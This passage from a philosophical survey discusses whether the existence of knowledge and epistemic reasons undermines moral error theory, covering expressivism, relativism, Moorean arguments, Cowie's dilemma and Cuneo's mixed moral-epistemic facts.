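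On this view, a radical sceptic is someone who judges beliefs by a standard that no belief can meet. Field remarks that such sceptics seem to disapprove of the policies they themselves follow, which he thinks is highly undesirable but not incoherent. Whether anyone knows anything then depends on which standard to adopt, and an obvious objection to the sceptic's standard is that it gives Maya the same verdict as her neighbour with the hat.

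But expressivism creates a problem for the moral sceptic. If a person can say that Amy knows it is raining without describing a normative fact, perhaps we can also call cruelty wrong without describing one. In that case, moral judgements don't contain the error that error theorists find in them. Someone who wants to be an expressivist about knowledge and an error theorist about morality has to show that we use "wrong" to describe categorical reasons but don't use "knows" or "justified" that way. Copp's account of morality raised much the same difficulty for a functional account of reasons for belief.

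### Whether inquiry needs epistemic facts

Expressivism is one of the main targets of Cuneo's defence of epistemic facts. Two other critics argue that it is worse off in epistemology than in ethics, because the philosophers who defend it are themselves engaged in inquiry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jon Kvanvig thinks that epistemic expressivism is incoherent, since any defence of it presupposes that certain norms of justification and explanation are true. For example, an expressivist might argue that we should accept the view because it explains our use of "knows" better than its rivals do. Michael Lynch objects that holding the view would require us to disengage from all our epistemic values, which we can't do while we are inquiring.

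Carter and Chrisman criticise these arguments without endorsing expressivism. An expressivist can reply to Kvanvig that someone can use a norm, and approve of using it, without thinking that it corresponds to a normative fact. Someone who prefers the better of two explanations is following a policy, and expressivists say that this is all anyone ever does. Kvanvig's objection succeeds only if following a norm requires believing that it is true in some more demanding sense, which expressivists deny. Lynch seems to confuse describing our values with giving them up. An expressivist can explain what caring about evidence consists in and still care about it.

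Error theorists can say that the arguments support their theory, meaning that the premises are true and make the conclusion likely. But if they add that we should therefore accept the theory, the theory itself implies that they have said something false. Expressivists can sincerely say that we should accept their theory, because they endorse believing what good arguments support.

As Field discusses, there is still a circle. To find out how well a policy of forming beliefs works, we have to gather facts, and we have to use some such policies to gather them. Realists about epistemic facts are in the same position, since nobody can test all their senses without relying on at least one of them. But a policy can still fail an evaluation that relies on it. For example, a person who trusts every thermometer will soon find two that disagree, and will then have to trust thermometers less.

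Field describes his view as combining expressivism with elements of relativism, which is another way to keep epistemic claims without absolute epistemic facts. On Paul Boghossian's account of relativism, as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism*, there are no absolute facts about what justifies what, so we should say only that a belief is justified *according to the epistemic system we accept*, and no facts make one system more correct than another. According to Galileo's system, his telescope would justify the belief that the earth moves, but according to that of Cardinal Bellarmine, who appealed to Scripture, it would not. Being justified would be like being legal, which requires no robustly normative facts. Boghossian argues that this position is incoherent. One difficulty is that an epistemic system seems to consist of general claims about what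 justifies what. The relativist thinks that no such claim is true as it stands, so it is unclear why agreeing with the system should matter. Martin Kusch defends a version of the position, while Crispin Wright replies that Boghossian has misdescribed relativists, who can say that "Galileo's belief is justified" is itself true, but only relatively. Relativism would let a moral sceptic keep justified beliefs, but the sceptic would have to explain why "cruelty is wrong" can't be relatively true as well.

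## Whether the existence of knowledge refutes the moral sceptic

If every attempt to avoid Premises 1 to 3 fails, nobody can know anything unless there are categorical, robustly normative reasons. Premise 4 can then be true only if nobody knows anything. The woman who has recited her phone number hundreds of times could reply that she obviously knows it, and that Premise 4 is therefore false. G. E. Moore thought that people could refute philosophical theories in this way, though it may seem too quick an answer to a view that philosophers have defended at length.

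### Moore's way of arguing

Moore's opponents doubted or denied that there is a world outside our minds. Moore held up one hand and then the other, and took this to prove that there is an external world, since he could not have hands if there were none. Bertrand Russell had given a sceptical argument that relied on four assumptions. Moore answered that he was more certain that he knew he was looking at a pencil than of any of the four. McPherson (2009) points out in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* that this is an unusual way to answer an argument, because it doesn't identify the mistake.

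It can still be reasonable. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* gives the example of someone who hears Zeno's arguments that nothing can move. She may be unable to say where they go wrong, but she can rationally conclude that they go wrong somewhere. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on companions in guilt arguments, Cowie and Rowland note that companions in guilt arguments have the same limitation. Similarly, the woman with the phone number has not found anything wrong with Mackie's reasons for being suspicious of objective values.

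Moore believed in moral facts but did not defend them like this. Ronald Dworkin, Thomas Nagel and Michael Huemer have done so. They argue that if moral error theory were true, it would not be wrong to torture innocent children for fun, and that we are more certain that this is wrong than we are of any premise in support of the theory. Cosker-Rowland offers a newer argument, which replaces the claim about torture with claims about knowledge:

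1. If moral error theory is true, nobody knows anything.
2. While thinking, I know that there is thought, and I also know that there are things I don't know. I am more certain of both these claims than of any premise in support of moral error theory.
3. So moral error theory is false.

The newer argument avoids some objections to the older one. Olson thinks we should become less certain that torture is wrong once we realise that evolution would have made us certain of it anyway. But nobody can mistakenly believe that there is thought, so no evolutionary explanation could undermine that belief. (This guarantees that the belief is true, but not that it is knowledge.) Streumer's reply to the older argument, that we cannot believe the error theory, doesn't help him here, because people can believe that nobody knows anything without believing the error theory.

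### McPherson's five tests

Certainty is not enough for a good Moorean argument. A believer in astrology may be so confident that no evidence would change his mind, but he can't refute astronomers by telling them so. McPherson thinks that our confidence matters only as indirect evidence. If two friends get different totals when they divide a bill, and both know that one of them is much better at sums, they can accept her total without finding the other's mistake. He proposes five tests for whether indirect evidence favours a common-sense claim over the theory that conflicts with it:

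- **Confidence.** How confident are we of the claim, compared with the theory? Confidence often reflects good evidence, though wishful thinking can produce it too.
- **Agreement.** Do people who have never studied philosophy accept the theory? It would be conceited to assume that their judgement is much worse than our own.
- **Disruption.** How much would we have to change our beliefs to accept the theory? Doubting that other people have minds affects many beliefs about one subject, while doubting the external world affects beliefs about nearly everything.
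- **Methods.** Does the theory conflict with our best ways of finding things out, such as perception and science?
- **Debunking.** Is there a credible explanation of why the claim would seem true even if it were not? "I am very beautiful" is a bad reply to someone who denies that anything is beautiful, because people tend to overrate themselves. "Some sunsets are beautiful" does not have this problem.

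McPherson applied the tests to the arguments about hands and torture, and Cosker-Rowland later applied them to the argument about knowledge.

| Test | "I have hands" | "Torturing children for fun is wrong" | "I know that there is thought" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the claim | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Support for the opposing theory outside philosophy | Almost none | Some | Almost none |
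| Disruption if we accept the theory | Nearly all beliefs about the world | Moral beliefs only | All beliefs about what people know, and many others |
| Conflict with our methods | Severe | Little | Severe |
| Credible debunking explanations of the claim | None | Many | None |

The claim about torture does worst on the last test. Psychologists have found that making people feel disgust affects their moral judgements. People also adjust their values to suit their position, as when a union leader changes his mind about strikes after a promotion. Gilbert Harman suggested that we consider harming people worse than failing to help them because rich and poor reached a tacit bargain. Everyone gains from a ban on harm, but a strict duty to help would cost the rich a great deal. McPherson claims only that these explanations are credible enough to lower our estimate of the evidence, not that they are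 correct.

He also wonders what exactly we are certain of. Perhaps we are certain that torturing children is wrong *rather than acceptable*, or that it is wrong if anything is. A moral error theorist doesn't think torture is acceptable, and can agree with the second claim.

Two other examples show how Moorean arguments can fail. Someone who first hears that a brick is mostly empty space might rap it with her knuckles and conclude that the physicists are wrong. This is a bad argument, because the science contradicts her and she may be confusing being solid with having no visible holes. Someone might also object to the theory that only particles without parts exist, and that they never make up anything larger, by pointing to a table with legs that come off. McPherson finds this unconvincing too, because we could accept the theory and keep nearly all our beliefs by replacing "there is a table"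 with "there are particles arranged like a table". He thinks the argument about torture is about as weak as the table argument, although he accepts that it might be enough against a poor argument for moral error theory.

Cosker-Rowland thinks the argument about knowledge is even stronger than Moore's. Cosker-Rowland's example of the disruption is that without believing in elementary mathematical knowledge, one would lose many other beliefs, such as that one is owed $156.02 in conference expenses. But to work out the expenses, a person only has to believe that the sums are right, not that anyone *knows* they are. A sceptic could treat knowledge the way the table's critics treat the table, and replace "Maya knows that it is 3 degrees" with "Maya has a true belief that reliably follows the temperature". This would leave most of our beliefs about arithmetic and the weather unchanged.

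The replacement is a little harder to accept than the one for tables, because the sceptic also has to deny that physicists have any reason to believe their results. That conflicts with how we normally think about science, even if physicists would go on making accurate predictions. The argument about knowledge therefore seems stronger than the one about the table but weaker than the one about hands.

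Its strength also depends on how plausible the first three premises were initially. The woman with the brick may have been certain that it was solid, but become less certain when she learned that "solid" can mean "containing no empty space". Similarly, someone might be certain that people know their phone numbers, then have doubts after learning that knowledge requires robustly normative reasons.

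Suppose a sceptic is 99.5 per cent confident that someone knows something and 90 per cent confident of Premise 4, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Premises 1 to 3 are all true. Possibilities in which nobody knows anything can make up at most 0.5 of those 10 percentage points. So if the sceptic learns only that the three premises are true, they should be at least 95 per cent confident that someone knows something, and therefore that Premise 4 is false. But a reliabilist who gave the three premises only a 0.5 per cent chance could respond to learning them by giving up the belief that anyone knows anything. The Moorean argument is thus most effective against sceptics who already took Premises 1 to 3 seriously, provided they were entitled to be so confident that people know things.

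### Cowie's comparison with numbers

Even if knowledge shows that there are categorical reasons for belief, a moral sceptic might accept those reasons and no others. Cowie defends this response in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work* (2014). He grants that epistemic facts exist and that they share every feature that makes error theorists suspicious of moral facts. But he thinks the usual arguments for epistemic facts rely on something special about those facts.

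One such argument is that denying epistemic reasons is self-defeating, because anyone who does so must also deny that there is any reason to agree with them. Cowie doubts that this shows the denial to be false, but he grants that it does for the sake of argument. Denying moral reasons isn't self-defeating in the same way, because there could be excellent epistemic reasons to deny them. Moral reasons also lack the link to knowledge that the argument from knowledge relies on. On Premises 1 and 2, the woman knows her phone number only if there is an epistemic reason to believe it, but her knowing it doesn't require a moral reason to do anything.

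Cowie compares this with a dispute about numbers. Numbers seem to be abstract objects, which have no effects on anything, and many philosophers are reluctant to believe in such objects. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that we should believe in numbers anyway, because science can't do without them. They did not conclude that abstract objects are unproblematic in general, or that their argument supported sets that science doesn't need. Cowie thinks that inferring moral reasons from epistemic ones would be like inferring that those sets exist because numbers do.

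He turns this into a dilemma for all companions in guilt arguments. If an argument for epistemic facts has no equally good counterpart of the same kind for moral facts, then moral and epistemic facts are not on a par. If it does have one, we can use that counterpart to defend morality directly, and the comparison with epistemic facts is redundant. For example, some philosophers find it absurd that no belief has any epistemic merit. But if it is equally absurd that there is nothing bad about torturing babies, we can say so without mentioning beliefs.

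The first half of the dilemma requires too much of the parity premise. In *Moral Error Theory, Explanatory Dispensability and the Limits of Guilt*, Wittwer agrees with Ramon Das and Cosker-Rowland that moral and epistemic facts need to share only the feature error theorists object to. They don't need to have the same evidence in their favour.

The second half of the dilemma leaves out the possibility that the argument for epistemic facts is more persuasive than the one for moral facts. McPherson's tests suggest that it is. An error theorist who is willing to deny that torture is wrong may still be reluctant to deny that people know their phone numbers, so the comparison with epistemic facts isn't redundant. According to Cowie and Rowland, Louise Hanson also rejects the dilemma, by distinguishing metaphysical from dialectical versions of companions in guilt arguments. This leaves the comparison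 with numbers, which raises the question whether someone can find categorical reasons too strange to believe in and then make an exception.

### Ghosts and ghouls

Zhou and Borchert use the example of Alice to explain what is wrong with the comparison. Alice rejected ghosts and ghouls because spooky things do not exist. Once she accepted ghosts, she could no longer reject ghouls for that reason. She could still reject ghouls because they are not needed in science, which would be a sensible new principle. Quine and Putnam could use the same principle to reject unnecessary sets.

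The moral sceptic would need a similar principle to exclude moral reasons. If epistemic reasons are special because denying them is self-defeating, the principle would be that we should reject anything whose denial is not self-defeating. But denying that trees exist is not self-defeating, so this principle would exclude almost everything. The sceptic could instead propose that we reject only those categorical reasons that knowledge does not require. This principle would not exclude trees, but it is hard to see why anyone who did not already want to exclude moral reasons should accept it.

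This is a good answer to a sceptic who claimed that there cannot be any categorical reasons, but it is less clear that it works against one who only thought them improbable. Zhou and Borchert discuss a more cautious Alice, who considers all magical creatures unlikely. One night she sees something like a demon eating corpses in a graveyard. She becomes much more confident that there are ghouls, but she can reasonably still doubt that there are werewolves. A moral sceptic might likewise accept epistemic reasons and still consider moral ones unlikely.

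Zhou and Borchert reply that Alice's reasoning depends on magical creatures being rare, and that it makes no sense to call categorical normativity rare, just as it makes no sense to call sets rare. But the sceptic can think categorical normativity is unlikely to exist without claiming that it is rare. Similarly, someone who accepts some sets can doubt that sets of another sort exist without saying anything about how common sets are.

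A better answer is to ask why the sceptic thought moral reasons improbable. Imagine two sceptics who both begin by thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that there are any categorical reasons. They divide it differently:

- The first gives 4 per cent to there being both moral and epistemic reasons, and 1 per cent to there being only epistemic ones.
- The second gives 0.5 per cent to there being both, and 4.5 per cent to there being only epistemic ones.

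If each then learns only that there are epistemic reasons, the first should think it 80 per cent likely that there are moral reasons too (4 out of 5), and the second should think it 10 per cent likely (0.5 out of 5).

The first sceptic's doubts about morality were mostly doubts about whether there could be categorical reasons at all. Error theorists who rely on the strangeness of such reasons seem to be in this position, so the example of the ghosts and ghouls works against them, even if they never claimed that categorical reasons were impossible. Cosker-Rowland made a similar point with the example of the daughter who inexplicably knows facts about an island.

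The second sceptic's position is consistent, but it needs a separate argument for thinking that if there are categorical reasons, they are probably all reasons for belief. Cowie's later argument, about whether epistemic reasons are anything more than evidential support, might provide one. Das replies that no argument, including this one, is likely to show that companions in guilt arguments are internally incoherent, and that the real dispute is whether epistemic reasons are categorical in the strong sense in which moral reasons are supposed to be. Finlay holds that moral reasons depend on ends or standards. Das thinks the error theorists' objections to this view apply equally to epistemic reasons, so epistemic reasons are categorical in the strong sense if moral reasons are.

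### Facts that explain nothing

The second sceptic could also argue that moral facts don't explain anything. We can explain why some people believed in witches without supposing that there were any, and this is a good reason to deny that there were. Joyce and Olson argue for moral error theory in a similar way. If we can explain our moral beliefs by evolution, without appealing to moral facts, those facts seem superfluous, and according to Ockham's razor we should deny that superfluous things exist.

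Street's work suggests that evolution may also be able to explain our beliefs about epistemic reasons without mentioning any epistemic facts. Wittwer argues that Ockham's razor still would not remove epistemic facts, because the razor is itself a principle about what we should believe. To use it against epistemic facts, a person would have to accept at least one epistemic fact and conclude that they should believe there are none. That combination is irrational, like thinking "it's raining, but I should believe that it isn't". Using the razor against moral facts involves no such conflict, so Wittwer concludes that the argument from explanation threatens only moral facts.

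Someone could try to avoid the conflict by weakening the razor, so that it implies only that we have no obligation to *accept* superfluous things. Wittwer answers that this is too weak. When we learn that witches explain nothing, we should conclude that there are none, not just feel free to have no opinion. Someone could also read the razor as mere advice for people who want true theories, with no robust authority. But the error theorist Wittwer defends has already accepted genuine epistemic facts, and so can treat the razor as one of them.

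The razor does not exclude trees, because trees explain a great deal. The principle that we should reject whatever we can deny without defeating ourselves does exclude them, so Wittwer's argument is better than Cowie's. Zhou and Borchert object that a related argument by Jack Woods only replaces Cowie's word "self-defeating" with "self-effacing". Their objection has some force against Wittwer's argument too. If epistemic facts are superfluous, the razor as stated applies to them, and our inability to apply it coherently does not show that they explain anything. It may show instead that the razor is too strong, and that we should accept some facts that explain nothing.

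In that case the moral sceptic needs a narrower razor that exempts epistemic facts but not moral ones. It could exempt whatever we need in order to reason about what to believe. But defenders of morality could then ask for another exemption, for whatever we need in order to reason about what to *do*. Wittwer notes that his argument does not rule out this reply.

Even if the argument from explanation succeeds, it does not rescue Premise 4. The sceptic who uses it believes in robustly normative reasons for belief and relies on one to reject moral facts. Such a person can know a great deal and still be a moral sceptic, but cannot be a general normative sceptic.

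### From reasons for belief to moral reasons

Even if Premise 4 is false because people have categorical reasons to believe things, it doesn't follow that a bystander has any reason to save a drowning child. An astronomer might claim that a certain star has no planets because only the sun could have any. Finding a planet around some other star would show that this argument was bad, but not that the astronomer was wrong about the first star.

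Showing that the sceptic's argument is bad still matters, because most people already think that the bystander has a reason to help. If the strangeness of categorical reasons was the only serious objection to that belief, and the objection fails, they can keep the belief. And if moral and epistemic reasons are the same relation, as Cosker-Rowland argued, the bystander's reason is not a new kind of thing. But this defence assumes that if there seem to be moral reasons, we can trust that appearance, and the debunking explanations that weakened the argument about torture also cast doubt on it.

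Cuneo has a more ambitious way of getting from epistemic facts to moral ones. He claims that some facts are both at once, such as the fact that someone has been negligent, dishonest, closed-minded or unduly partial. Cowie, who discusses the argument as an objection to his own view, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. We are entitled to believe in whatever facts we have to presuppose in order to theorise about the world.
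2. We theorise in imperfect conditions, in which it is often unclear what our evidence supports.
3. In such conditions, we have to presuppose facts that are both moral and epistemic.
4. So we are entitled to believe in these mixed facts, and therefore in moral facts.

Suppose a chemist reads two conflicting reports about a drug and learns that the author of one left out results she did not like. The chemist calls this author dishonest and trusts the other report. This seems to criticise the author both as a source of evidence and as a person. If chemists can't do without such judgements, and some of those judgements are true, there seem to be moral facts.

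Cowie thinks an epistemic error theorist could deny nearly every step. Theorising might require only evidence and certain goals, not reasons. Even if theorising presupposes certain facts, that may not entitle us to believe in them. Mixed concepts such as dishonesty might be useful shortcuts we could do without. A person might be negligent or careless even if there are no facts about right and wrong.

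The third reply is the most convincing. The chemist needs to know that the author leaves out unwelcome results, since this makes her reports unreliable. It doesn't matter for chemistry whether leaving them out was also wrong. If a faulty machine had deleted the same results, the chemist would have discounted the report in the same way without blaming the machine.

Benjamin Winokur objects that Cuneo's appeal to mixed facts fails to support moral realism even if theorising requires epistemic facts. The chemist, for example, may well need epistemic reasons to trust one report more than the other, but this doesn't show that she also needs the moral part of the concept of dishonesty.

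Cuneo could answer that we can't always separate the two halves. Whether a reviewer is *unduly* partial to her friends' work, for example, may depend on what she owes to other authors. But someone who only wanted to know how far to trust her reviews could ask how often she had praised results that nobody managed to repeat. The answer might leave out part of what we mean by "unduly partial", but it would be enough for this purpose.

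Cuneo's argument, if it succeeds, does not depend on any similarity between moral and epistemic reasons, so Cowie counts it as a direct argument for moral facts. Hallvard Lillehammer distinguishes companions in guilt arguments that work by analogy from those that work by entailment, and Cuneo's argument about mixed facts works by entailment. The argument also needs more than the existence of knowledge, because it relies on claims about how people have to conduct inquiries. Nina can know that there is a cat on the wall, and a person who is thinking can know that there is thought, without either having to judge whether anyone has been negligent or dishonest.
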